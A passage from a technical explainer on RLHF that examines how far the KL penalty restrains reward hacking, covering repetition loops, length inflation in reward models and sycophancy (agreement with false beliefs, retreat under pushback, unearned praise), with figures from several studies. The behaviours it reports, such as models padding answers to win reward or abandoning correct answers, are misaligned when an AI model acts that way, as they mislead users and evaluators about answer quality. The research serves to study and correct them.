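The explicit penalty may also matter less than its prominence suggests. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accepts the Bayesian account but reports that the penalty often changes little compared with stopping training once the policy reaches a certain divergence. In the findings it cites, a penalised run scored higher on the reward model at the same divergence, but its true reward was no higher. PPO also limits the size of each update, so the policy moves gradually even without the penalty.

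These objections don't change how far a habit must move a policy from the reference model. If the reference model produces a certain class of answer with probability p, a policy that writes only such answers is at least ln(1/p) nats away, whatever algorithm produced it and whether or not training has finished. Stopping early at 10 nats, like a penalty, rules out the gibberish in the example but leaves flattery well within the limit.

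Imperfect training may favour common exploits even more than the formula does. A reinforcement learning algorithm learns from answers that the policy has written. If a tenth of them are flattering, the bonus for flattery appears in every batch. A string with a probability of e^−200 never comes up, so even at β = 0.04, where the formula favours gibberish, a real run might settle permanently on flattery. This protection against gibberish is unreliable, because a policy can approach strange text in small steps, each of which raises the reward a little. Ziegler and colleagues got gibberish when they removed the penalty, and Stiennon and colleagues got it at 250 nats.

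Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't explain why, in one group's experiments, the average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence throughout training. The optimal policy has this property in the simple case where the rewards of the reference model's answers follow a bell curve. If the standard deviation is σ, the optimal policy gains σ²/β in reward at a divergence of σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ times the square root of twice the divergence. A partly trained policy need not follow the same path, so this agreement is encouraging but doesn't explain the observation.

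### Degenerate text that is not rare

Repetition is a harder case because repetitive text can be unreadable and still quite probable. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 continue a story about unicorns in the Andes by searching for highly probable text. The result named the National Autonomous University of Mexico over and over. They found that each repetition of a phrase made the next one more probable for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including randomly chosen ones. The long texts that the model gave the highest probability were often repetitive.

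In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured the effect in a 750-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia articles. They fed it sentences repeated up to a hundred times and recorded the probability of each token. After one repetition, more than 90% of the tokens were more likely than the first time, even in sentences made of random tokens. Further repetitions raised the probabilities until they levelled off. In the human-written articles, only about 0.02% of sentences repeated the one before. The training text may be part of the cause, since *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) found that the amount of repetition in a model's training data correlates strongly with the amount in its output.

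The penalty is therefore high for starting a loop and low for continuing it. If the reference model gives each token of an established loop a probability of 0.95, another 200 tokens add about 10 nats to the penalty, whereas 200 tokens of the gibberish in the worked example would add 1,000. A reward that keeps rising with length could outweigh the loop's total penalty.

Something like this has happened in training for mathematical reasoning, where the reward partly depended on length. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 began to lengthen its reasoning by repeating itself on hard questions it couldn't solve. A separate penalty on repeated word sequences shortened the reasoning and improved the results. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) describes training that includes a KL term and still adds a repetition penalty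 to prevent loops, so its developers evidently didn't expect the KL term to be enough. *DharmaOCR* (2026) describes the same self-reinforcing loops in newer models that read text from images.

Holtzman and colleagues also sampled from GPT-2 without any restriction, and the text tended to drift into nonsense. At each step, tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens each had a very small probability, but together they had enough for the model to pick one fairly often, and one bad choice led to others. Nonsense of some kind was therefore likely, even though any particular piece of it was very improbable. If a reward model had favoured incoherent text in general, a policy could have moved towards it with only a small penalty. The unpenalised policy of 2019 instead settled on a specific string that its classifier scored highly, and the penalty for settling on a specific string is large.

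These cases fit the penalty's formula, but they change the description of what it prevents. The penalty is smaller for text that is more probable under the reference model, and fluent text is usually more probable than unreadable text. When unreadable text is probable, as in a loop, the penalty does little to prevent it.

### The same charge for good and bad answers

The result of the worked example would be the same if the answers with probability 0.1 and reward 1 corrected a dangerous mistake in the question instead of being flattering. Their probability would still rise to 86%, with a divergence of 1.6 nats. The penalty depends only on two probabilities, and neither contains any information about whether an answer is good.

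The penalty can hold back rare good behavior more than common faults. Suppose the reference model checks its arithmetic in only 1% of its answers, and the reward model correctly gives those answers one extra point. At β = 0.25, checking rises to 36%. Flattery that starts at 10% and earns the same bonus rises to 86%. The penalty is the same for a correct proof that the reference model produces once in a million attempts and a piece of nonsense with the same probability.

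Raising β restrains genuine improvements as well as flattery. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, note that multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect on the best policy as dividing β by that constant. Doubling β therefore has the same effect as halving every difference in reward, including those that reflect real quality. In the example, limiting flattery to 20% would take a β of about 1.2, which would also limit an equally common and equally rewarded genuine improvement to 20%.

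## Length: from a side effect to the main source of reward gains, 2023 to 2026

By 2023, several teams had noticed that models trained on human preferences write longer answers, and most had dismissed this as a side effect of PPO. In October 2023, Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the reward gain came from the extra length and found that it was almost all of the gain on one of their three datasets. They also tested whether a stronger KL penalty would keep the answers short.

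### Comparing answers of equal length

The team trained Llama-7B, an open model from Meta, on three sets of comparisons. WebGPT contains 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions. Stack contains 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions on Stack Exchange, where upvotes determine which answer counts as better. RLCD contains 40,000 pairs of conversational replies, none judged by people. A language model wrote both replies in each pair, one of them after an instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs", and the dataset counts that one as worse.

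With β at 0.04, PPO raised the average length from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues calculated the gain at equal length by averaging the rises in reward within their 20-token bins, weighted by the number of answers in each. The rest of the gain comes from the policy writing longer answers.

| Dataset | Total reward gain | Gain at equal length | Share of the total |
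|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| RLCD | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |
| Stack | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |

Stack's starting answers were already close to the length limit, so the policy had little room to gain by writing more. The WebGPT figure is uncertain because training lengthened the answers so much that few length bins held answers from both before and after. The team therefore repeated the analysis on policies trained with a stronger penalty. The share of the gain that remained at equal length was then 15% on WebGPT, 19% on RLCD and 57% on Stack, so length still accounted for most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD. A gain at equal length isn't necessarily a gain in quality either, since it could come from confident phrasing or anything else that the reward model scores highly.

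One WebGPT question is why adults don't roll out of bed. Before PPO, the model answered in one sentence about muscle memory. Afterwards, it wrote seven sentences, all in readable English and on topic. It covered muscle control, discomfort, the danger of falling, people who choose to stay in one position, and medical conditions and their treatment, then concluded that it was mostly "a matter of choice and comfort".

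### A reward for length alone

If the learned reward mostly pays for length, a reward that measures nothing else should work about as well. Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula:

reward = 1 − | length / L − 1 |

The reward depends only on the answer's length and reaches its maximum of 1 when that length equals the target L, which they set to 156 tokens for WebGPT, 120 for RLCD and 250 for Stack. They trained one policy on this reward with the usual penalty and another with β set to zero. For comparison, they also drew eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest.

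A panel of 12 simulated annotators, built on OpenAI's models, chose between each policy's answers and the starting model's. The table gives the win rates and, in brackets, the average lengths in tokens.

| Method | WebGPT | RLCD | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward, with penalty | 58% (230) | 63% (94) | 58% (257) |
| Length reward, with penalty | 56% (118) | 64% (98) | 59% (252) |
| Length reward, no penalty | 53% (167) | 51% (163) | 58% (248) |
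| Longest of eight answers | 48% (141) | 52% (117) | 57% (249) |

The formula reproduced nearly all of the improvement from the learned reward. On Stack, this may well be simply because the simulated judges rate long answers higher. On WebGPT, however, training on length evidently changed something else about the answers as well. The policy trained on length beat the starting model with answers averaging only 118 tokens, while the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and slightly lost to it.

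Removing the penalty made answers longer on WebGPT and RLCD, but win rates fell to 53% and 51%, neither a significant improvement over the starting model. Singhal and colleagues hypothesize that this is because the penalty discourages repetition. On this account, the penalty makes padding more pleasant to read without stopping it, because a policy that still has to reach the target length must use text the starting model might have written, such as further detail and description.

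The experiment doesn't isolate the cause. On RLCD, the policy without a penalty overshot its target length by 43 tokens, into the range where the length reward falls, so that run did not optimise its own reward very well. On Stack, the two policies wrote answers of nearly the same length and won at nearly the same rate. The team also sampled every answer with a setting that discourages repeated words, so the judges may have disliked something other than simple loops. The idea is still consistent with the penalty's formula.

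### Tripling the penalty

The team reasoned that a policy closer to the starting model should also stay closer to its answer length, so they raised β from 0.04 to 0.12. Larger values kept training from converging. The average lengths, in tokens, were:

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| β = 0.04 | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| β = 0.12 | 120 | 250 | 97 |

On WebGPT, the stronger penalty removed most of the growth in answer length. On Stack it removed only 7 of the 54 added tokens, and on RLCD the answers were slightly longer than with the standard penalty. The stronger penalty also reduced the reward gain on all three datasets, by about a quarter to two-thirds, and the simulated judges preferred the policy trained with it to the standard one only 43% to 45% of the time.

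The penalty affected length on WebGPT more than the earlier example of a model that is equally likely to stop at any point would predict. In that example, going from 100 to 230 tokens adds 0.47 nats, or 0.06 points of penalty at β = 0.12, against a reward gain of around 0.8. But the starting model's WebGPT answers varied less in length than the example assumes, and they were seldom as long as the trained policy's. If one in a thousand were, writing only such answers would add 6.9 nats. The penalty would then be 0.28 points at the standard setting and 0.83 at the tripled one, and the second figure is about equal to the reward gain. The figure of one in a thousand is a guess, but the penalty can restrain length in this way when the reference model rarely writes long answers. On RLCD, the lengths before and after training overlapped more, and the penalty did not shorten the answers.

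Another possible explanation is that a stronger penalty may have slowed training, since the runs lasted only 150 to 200 steps. Singhal and colleagues tried several other changes to PPO, including a length penalty, but in every run that converged the answers still ended up longer than at the start. They concluded that the reward models were the main cause.

### Why reward models favour length

The comparisons lean slightly towards longer answers. Always choosing the longer answer would match the label 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. If two answers differed only in length, the Bradley-Terry formula would convert these rates into reward bonuses of 0.23, 0.39 and 0.54 points for the longer one.

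The reward models favored longer answers much more strongly than their training data did. Singhal and colleagues had each reward model score sets of eight answers to the same prompt and measured the correlation between score and length, where 1 would mean that the score rises in a straight line with length. The averages were 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. WebGPT had the smallest length imbalance in its data but the strongest correlation in its reward model, so the imbalance can't be the whole cause.

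To test this, the team discarded comparisons until longer answers won exactly as often as they lost, whatever the difference in length. The correlation disappeared on WebGPT and Stack. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy on new comparisons fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, so it had apparently learned little apart from length. On Stack, accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%, so that reward model had learned something else too. On RLCD, the correlation stayed at 0.62 even though length no longer predicted the label, perhaps because other features that accompany length, such as the amount of detail, still did.

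The way reward models learn probably explains part of this. The team trained reward models for five passes over the data and recorded how far each model scored the preferred answer above the other one in each comparison. For most comparisons the gap stayed near zero, meaning the model never learned to tell the two answers apart. The preferred answer was usually the longer one when the model was confidently right, and nearly always the shorter one when it was confidently wrong.

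A small set of easy examples may therefore dominate what the network learns. A network can easily detect length, but it needs some knowledge of magnets to judge an answer about them. The measurements are averaged over training, however, so they show which comparisons are easy but are only weak evidence of the order in which the network learns features. A reward model with 13 billion parameters was only slightly more accurate than one with 7 billion, which gives little reason to expect a modest increase in size to solve the problem.

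Human raters contribute as well. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, published in the same month, expected annotators to favour longer answers. They trained a reward model on a dataset of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic, had it score 4,000 answers, and found that the score rose strongly with length. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, adds that people often find complex answers hard to evaluate, and calls the exploitation of writing style, especially length, the most common form of reward hacking. A rater who can't check five paragraphs on tax law may give credit for the apparent effort. But the most imbalanced of the three datasets, RLCD, had no raters. A model wrote its replies, and presumably wrote more for replies that were meant to be helpful.

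Shen and colleagues describe length as a confounder, a feature that goes along with what people want and also affects the reward directly. This bias is hard to catch by the usual method of testing a reward model on comparisons held out from its training data. If longer answers win in the training data, they also win in the held-out data, so a reward model that relies on length can do very well on both. It goes wrong when a policy writes answers that are longer but no better, which were rare in the comparisons.

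An experiment on harmlessness supports the view that the reward determines the direction in which length changes. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on comparisons about harmlessness, where the shortest answer is often a refusal. Its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, and PPO on that reward did not lengthen the answers, although they eventually began to look strange. Answers can also grow without PPO. With DPO, which has no separate reward model, they grew from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD.

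### When the longer answer is better

Some of the extra length is useful. Another WebGPT prompt is a multiple-choice question about which mixture a strong magnet will separate. Before PPO, the model chose paper cups and plastic cups. Afterwards, it correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, then discussed the other options for a paragraph. A reader would reasonably prefer the second answer, even though the extra paragraph was unnecessary.

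Comparisons don't show how much of that preference was due to the information in the paragraph rather than its length. Lamparth and colleagues argue that features such as length are partly informative about quality, and that many different reward functions fit the same set of preferences. One function might reward the information in long answers, and another the length itself. As long as length and information occur together in the data, both functions predict the same choices, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind won't distinguish them. The functions assign different rewards once a policy learns to write longer answers without adding information.

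So the 2% on WebGPT doesn't mean that the other 98% of the improvement was worthless, since answers in the longer bins may explain more. However, a length-only reward, which ignored information, did as well as the learned reward according to simulated judges. The learned reward therefore showed no advantage in distinguishing useful length from padding, though this evidence depends on how reliable those judges are.

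### Scoring models as if their answers were equally long

By then, automatic judges had become the standard way to compare chat models. AlpacaEval, a widely used test, gives a model 805 instructions and asks OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to compare each answer with one from a baseline model. The model's score is its win rate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that telling the baseline model to answer in as much detail as possible raised its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 64.3%, while telling it to be as concise as possible without leaving out necessary information lowered the rate to 22.9%.

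Their correction estimates how often the judge would prefer a model if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Like Stiennon and colleagues in 2020, they use a logistic regression, which here predicts each of the judge's choices from three terms:

P(judge prefers the model) = logistic( model + length + instruction )

The first term measures how good the model is in general. The third allows for instructions that the baseline finds easy or hard. The length term is

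φ · tanh( difference in length / standard deviation of that difference )

where φ is a number that the regression fits for each model. The tanh function flattens out, so an answer that is already much longer than the baseline's gains little from being longer still. Once they have fitted the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all 805 instructions. The result is the length-controlled win rate.

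Suppose the judge prefers a model's answer with 60% probability, which is 0.41 on the logistic scale. The answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and φ is 0.5. The length term is then 0.5 × 0.76, or 0.38. Removing it leaves 0.03, a win probability of about 51%, so nearly all of the apparent advantage came from length.

With the correction, the baseline model's scores under the two instructions ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The ranking of models also moved closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The rank correlation across 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). The models that lost the most places were open models trained with RLHF, as we would expect if their developers had been optimising for AlpacaEval.

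Dubois and colleagues also guarded against an exploit of the correction. A developer could shorten answers wherever a model was doing badly, and the regression would then attribute the losses to length and remove them. To prevent this, they added a small penalty for large values of φ, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model before length.

Chatbot Arena's voters may themselves favor surface features, so agreement with them is limited evidence that the correction has removed a bias. The correction also treats the entire effect of length as unwanted. A model whose answers are longer because they contain a necessary warning loses some credit for the warning, at least to the extent that its wins correlate with the length of its answers.

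### Newer reward models can penalise length

Developers responded to these findings by curating their comparisons to remove the preference for long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models to see how well this had worked. One was an older DeBERTa-based model from the OpenAssistant project. The other four were close to the state of the art, with three from the Skywork series and one from the Allen Institute for AI.

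They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, because a correct solution can be short or long. For each problem, they had Llama 3.1 8B write a correct solution and an incorrect one of similar length (171 and 184 words on average). The model then rewrote the correct solution with more explanation, which raised its average length to 477 words. A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often before and after this rewrite.

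The table gives those rates. Its last column shows the average correlation between reward and length among answers to the same prompt, from a separate test on open-ended AlpacaEval prompts with 64 answers each.

| Reward model | Prefers short correct solution | Prefers long correct solution | Reward–length correlation, open-ended prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +0.168 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | +0.088 |
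| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | +0.065 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −0.061 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | +0.134 |

The DeBERTa model couldn't tell correct solutions from wrong ones when they were equally long, but it seemed competent when the correct one was longer. The newer models had the opposite fault. The Allen Institute's model preferred a short wrong solution to a long correct one 44% of the time, compared with 19% when both were short. Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection in the training data. Part of the drop in accuracy may be due to mistakes or clumsiness that an 8-billion-parameter model introduced when it lengthened its own solutions, but a reward model should still prefer a clumsy correct solution to a wrong one.

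On open-ended prompts, four of the five reward models still favoured longer answers, though far less than the reward models of 2023, whose scores had correlations with length of 0.55 to 0.72. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different prompts and answers. Skywork-Llama-8B gave lower scores to long mathematics solutions but mildly favoured long answers elsewhere, so a single number for a model's length bias can be misleading.

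The size of the correlation between length and score also depends on how it is calculated. It averaged about 0.32 when Fein and colleagues pooled the answers to all the AlpacaEval prompts, but 0.10 within individual prompts. Some of the pooled correlation comes from differences between prompts, for instance if a request for an essay gets longer and higher-scoring answers than a request for a date. Optimisation works within a prompt, where the policy learns which of several answers to the same question scores best. Fein and colleagues make a similar criticism of length-controlled win rates, which fit one correction across all instructions, although the effect of length may differ from one instruction to the next.

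### Answers that still double in length

Responses have kept getting longer even when the reward model has a weaker bias toward length. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on chat prompts. Their reward model was Skywork-Llama-8B, which has a correlation of +0.134 in the table above.

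They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a successor to PPO that scores several answers to the same prompt, here eight, and compares them. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. When the eight answers are about equally good, their rewards are close together, and the division enlarges the small differences between them. A slight bonus for length can then have a large influence on training.

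| Model | Arena-Hard-Auto score | Tokens | AlpacaEval score, length-controlled | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B after | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-8B before | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B after | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |

These runs used a KL penalty, but β was only 0.001. By the earlier estimate, doubling the length of an answer adds about 0.31 nats, which increases the penalty by only about 0.0003 points at that setting, while GRPO rescales the rewards to a standard deviation of 1. The runs are therefore weak evidence about what a strong penalty would have done. They show that training with a common method and one of the better reward models of 2025 still doubles the length of answers when nothing else limits it.

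Answers also grow longer when a program checks the final result instead of a reward model, but Li and colleagues attribute that growth to a different cause, namely that more reasoning slightly raises the chance of a correct answer. In their GRPO runs on mathematics, which used no KL penalty, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's answers grew from 3,994 to 5,006 tokens on a set of 500 problems without becoming more accurate. On the harder problems of a 2024 competition, its answers shrank from 13,213 to 11,079 tokens, and its accuracy rose from 52.4% to 57.1%.

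In the chat runs, where answers grew longer, the smaller model's score rose 19 points after training on Arena-Hard-Auto, which Li and colleagues scored without correcting for length. Its score fell 6 points on AlpacaEval, with the correction. The tests use different prompts, so the length correction may not explain the whole difference. The larger model's scores rose on both tests, but when the team trained it again with a reward that discounts long answers, it scored 92.8 on Arena-Hard-Auto with an average of 1,178 tokens, almost exactly its average before training.

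## Agreement and flattery: what raters prefer and what training amplifies, 2022 to 2026

Sycophancy is harder to measure than length, which is just a token count. Agreeing with users is a fault only when they are wrong, and praise is a fault only when the work doesn't deserve it. Researchers also use the term for several behaviours, and training doesn't affect them all in the same way.

### Agreement, retreat and praise

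Suppose a user believes that an egg yolk is firm after four minutes of boiling. If the user says so in the question and the model confirms it, the model has agreed with a false belief. If the model answers "ten minutes", then apologises and changes its answer when the user objects, it has given way under pushback. If it tells the user that the question shows real culinary insight, it has given unearned praise, whether or not its answer is correct.

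Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for several forms of sycophancy. Adding a hesitant wrong answer to factual questions lowered the assistants' accuracy by up to 27%. When users credited famous poems to the wrong poet and requested an analysis, the assistants often repeated the error, even though they could name the right poet when asked. The researchers also challenged correct answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

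To test praise, they asked for comments on mathematics solutions, arguments and poems, and varied whether the user claimed to like the text, dislike it or have written it. The comments became more positive when the user claimed to like the text or to have written it, and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it. Because the text stayed the same and only the user's claim about it changed, they didn't have to decide how much praise it deserved.

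Most later studies measure agreement or retreat, and few measure praise. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, counted five main ways of measuring sycophancy and found that researchers had not tested whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, give some evidence that sycophancy itself takes distinct forms, beyond the differences in how it is measured. They compared three hypothesised modes of sycophancy across 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier that saw only the model's text identified the mode 57.8% of the time, but the model's internal activations separated the modes perfectly from the fourteenth layer on. Some of that separation may come from the situations, because the modes respond most strongly to different inputs. Still, a single sycophancy score could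 easily hide a rise in one behaviour and a fall in another.

### How sycophantic models are before preference training

Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) ran the best-known early test, in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. In each prompt, the user gives a short biography that reveals an opinion on politics, philosophy or language research, then asks the model to choose between two positions. The test measures how often the model agrees with the user's opinion, which need not be false. A model that ignored the biography would agree about half the time.

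According to Shapira and colleagues, this work was among the first to find that sycophancy tends to rise with model size. *Are You Sure?* (2023) credits it with suggesting that RLHF causes sycophancy by training models to maximise human preference scores. But Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, note that it also found that large pretrained models already tended to agree with the user, and that RLHF neither added to this tendency nor removed it. They also describe conflicting attempts to repeat the result. One researcher found little or no tendency to agree with the user in OpenAI's pretrained models, while a team testing Google's PaLM found it in pretrained models with 62 billion or more parameters.

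Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, repeated the opinion test on three open model families whose developers had released a checkpoint after each stage of training. They added two tests, SycEval and ELEPHANT. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question over four increasingly forceful rebuttals. ELEPHANT gives the model requests for advice and moral judgment, and a judge checks its responses for emotional validation, reluctance to give direct guidance and acceptance of the user's framing. Of the three tests, ELEPHANT comes closest to measuring flattery, although some of the comfort it counts may be appropriate.

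| Test | Model | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | Preference-trained | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
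| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

The KL penalty usually measures distance from the fine-tuned model, so that model's column matters most here. The fine-tuned models agreed with the user's opinion 80% to 92% of the time. By the formula ln(1/p), a policy that always agreed could be as little as 0.09 to 0.23 nats away, and that distance would subtract at most 0.06 points of reward at β = 0.25. A policy that always gave way to rebuttals could be as little as 0.50 to 0.68 nats away, which would subtract up to 0.17 points.

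These figures are minimums, because averaging over questions hides the differences between questions. For example, a model might always agree on four questions out of five and almost never on the fifth. Making it also agree on the fifth would add a large divergence on that question. Even so, agreement is nothing like the rare strings that the penalty was designed to prevent.

### Why agreement and retreat have different origins

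Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five open model families on multiple-choice questions, with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B". They measured the model's lead, which is the log-probability of its own answer minus that of the suggested one, and the push, which is how much the sentence reduced that lead. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead, so a push of 1.5 overturns a lead of 1 but not a lead of 2.

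Later training made the leads about two to twenty times larger. A trained model may therefore change its answer less often than its pretrained version even when the user's claim moves it just as much. Every pretrained model was already moved more by a professor's claim than by a claim from a stranger who is usually wrong. However, mentioning an option without endorsing it, as in "One of the listed options is B", had a third to three-quarters of the effect of a user insisting on it. Some of the agreement measured in such tests may therefore be an effect of repeating a letter.

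Retreat followed a different pattern. When the user objected without giving a reason or an alternative, the three pretrained models that could take this test mostly kept their correct answers. The released models gave up more than half of the answers they held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. Supervised fine-tuning was enough to produce this behavior. A penalty measured from the raw pretrained model might therefore restrain retreat, but one measured from the fine-tuned model uses a reference that already retreats.

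This seems to contradict Yang and colleagues, whose pretrained models abandoned 59% to 78% of their correct answers. But SycEval's rebuttals include justifications and citations, and a model that continues text might well follow a cited argument even if it ignores a bare objection. The two studies agree more on the effects of fine-tuning. In both, preference training made Tülu 3 less likely to give way, while OLMo models (version 2 in one study, version 3 in the other) became more likely to give way at each later stage.

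Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy. They also searched the training data for examples that activate an internal direction associated with agreement, and the top-scoring datasets all came from supervised fine-tuning. They acknowledge that these scores don't prove causation. Open fine-tuning datasets also often contain answers written by earlier chat models, which had preference training too, so some of the fine-tuned models' tendency to agree may have come from the earlier models' raters.

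### What raters reward

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of sycophancy in hh-rlhf, the Anthropic comparisons that many teams have used to train reward models. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers using 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. They then used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, with the others held equal. The regression predicted new choices with 71.3% accuracy, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

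Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which response raters preferred, though not always the best. Truthfulness also raised a response's chance of being preferred, but no single feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points. At β = 0.1, a 56% preference for agreement would take a policy from agreeing half the time to agreeing 92% of the time, if nothing else in the reward opposed it.

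The regression can't show whether the agreement was a fault, since raters should prefer an answer that matches a true belief. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore sorted users' claims by whether they were valid. Their automatic grader also scored how strongly each answer agreed with the user. On a test sample of 299 answers, the grader matched the majority judgment of three of the researchers 92% of the time.

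They examined three datasets. The comparisons in HH-RLHF come from crowdworkers acting as users, those in Chatbot Arena from real users, and those in Community Alignment from annotators in five countries. Each gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more, minus the share in which it agreed less.

| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less | Gap for valid factual claims | Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
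|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +4.1 | −2.3 |

When the two answers differed in how much they agreed with the user, raters chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Community Alignment and 52% in Chatbot Arena. In the first two datasets, raters favored agreement more strongly for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones, as they should. In Chatbot Arena, the preference for agreement was strongest where it did the most harm, for instance when a user wanted support for a bad judgment about another person.

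### Convincing falsehoods and bare corrections

Raters can also reward a sycophantic answer because they don't realise it is wrong. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 266 misconceptions, some from existing sources and others written by GPT-4. For each misconception, a model wrote 4,096 answers supporting the user's mistake, and the researchers kept the one that a reward model scored highest. They then used Claude 2's preference model (Anthropic's term for its reward model) to compare this answer with two kinds of correction.

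The reward model scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still won 45% of the time. The 95% figure is hard to interpret because the sycophantic answer was the most persuasive of thousands, while the bare correction gave no details. A reward model that just gave higher scores to longer or more explanatory answers might have produced the same result.

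The researchers also had five crowdworkers compare each sycophantic answer with an explained correction, without looking anything up. The crowdworkers usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. None of them was the user who had stated the misconception, so their mistakes can't come from enjoying the flattery, though some may have believed the same falsehood.

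### From biased comparisons to a reward tilt

Shapira and colleagues worked out when preferences like these give agreement a higher average reward than correction, which is the reward tilt in their amplification theorems. For one prompt, take every pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer, and let P be the share of raters who would choose the agreeing answer. Their measure of rater bias is the average log-odds of that choice:

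B = average of log( P / (1 − P) )

If a Bradley-Terry reward model fits the raters exactly, the scores of the two answers in each pair differ by log( P / (1 − P) ), so the tilt equals B. If B is positive, optimising against the reward will at first increase agreement.

B can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so absurd that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but the rare heavy losses pull B down to 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09.

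Real reward models don't fit raters exactly, so Shapira and colleagues also derived a bound for imperfect fits. If every probability lies between δ and 1 − δ, and the fitted probabilities are wrong by ε on average, the tilt is at least

B − ε / ( δ(1 − δ) )

With δ = 0.1 and an average error of three percentage points, the amount subtracted is 0.33, so the theorem guarantees a positive tilt only if raters favour agreement by more than about 58% to 42%. Many real preferences are weaker than that, and for those the theorem does not determine the direction of the tilt.

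Measure B concerns agreement with whatever the user believes, so raters can be biased towards agreement on both sides of a political question. Balancing a dataset between left-wing and right-wing prompts would not remove this bias, because a reward model could learn from both kinds of prompt that agreement is good.

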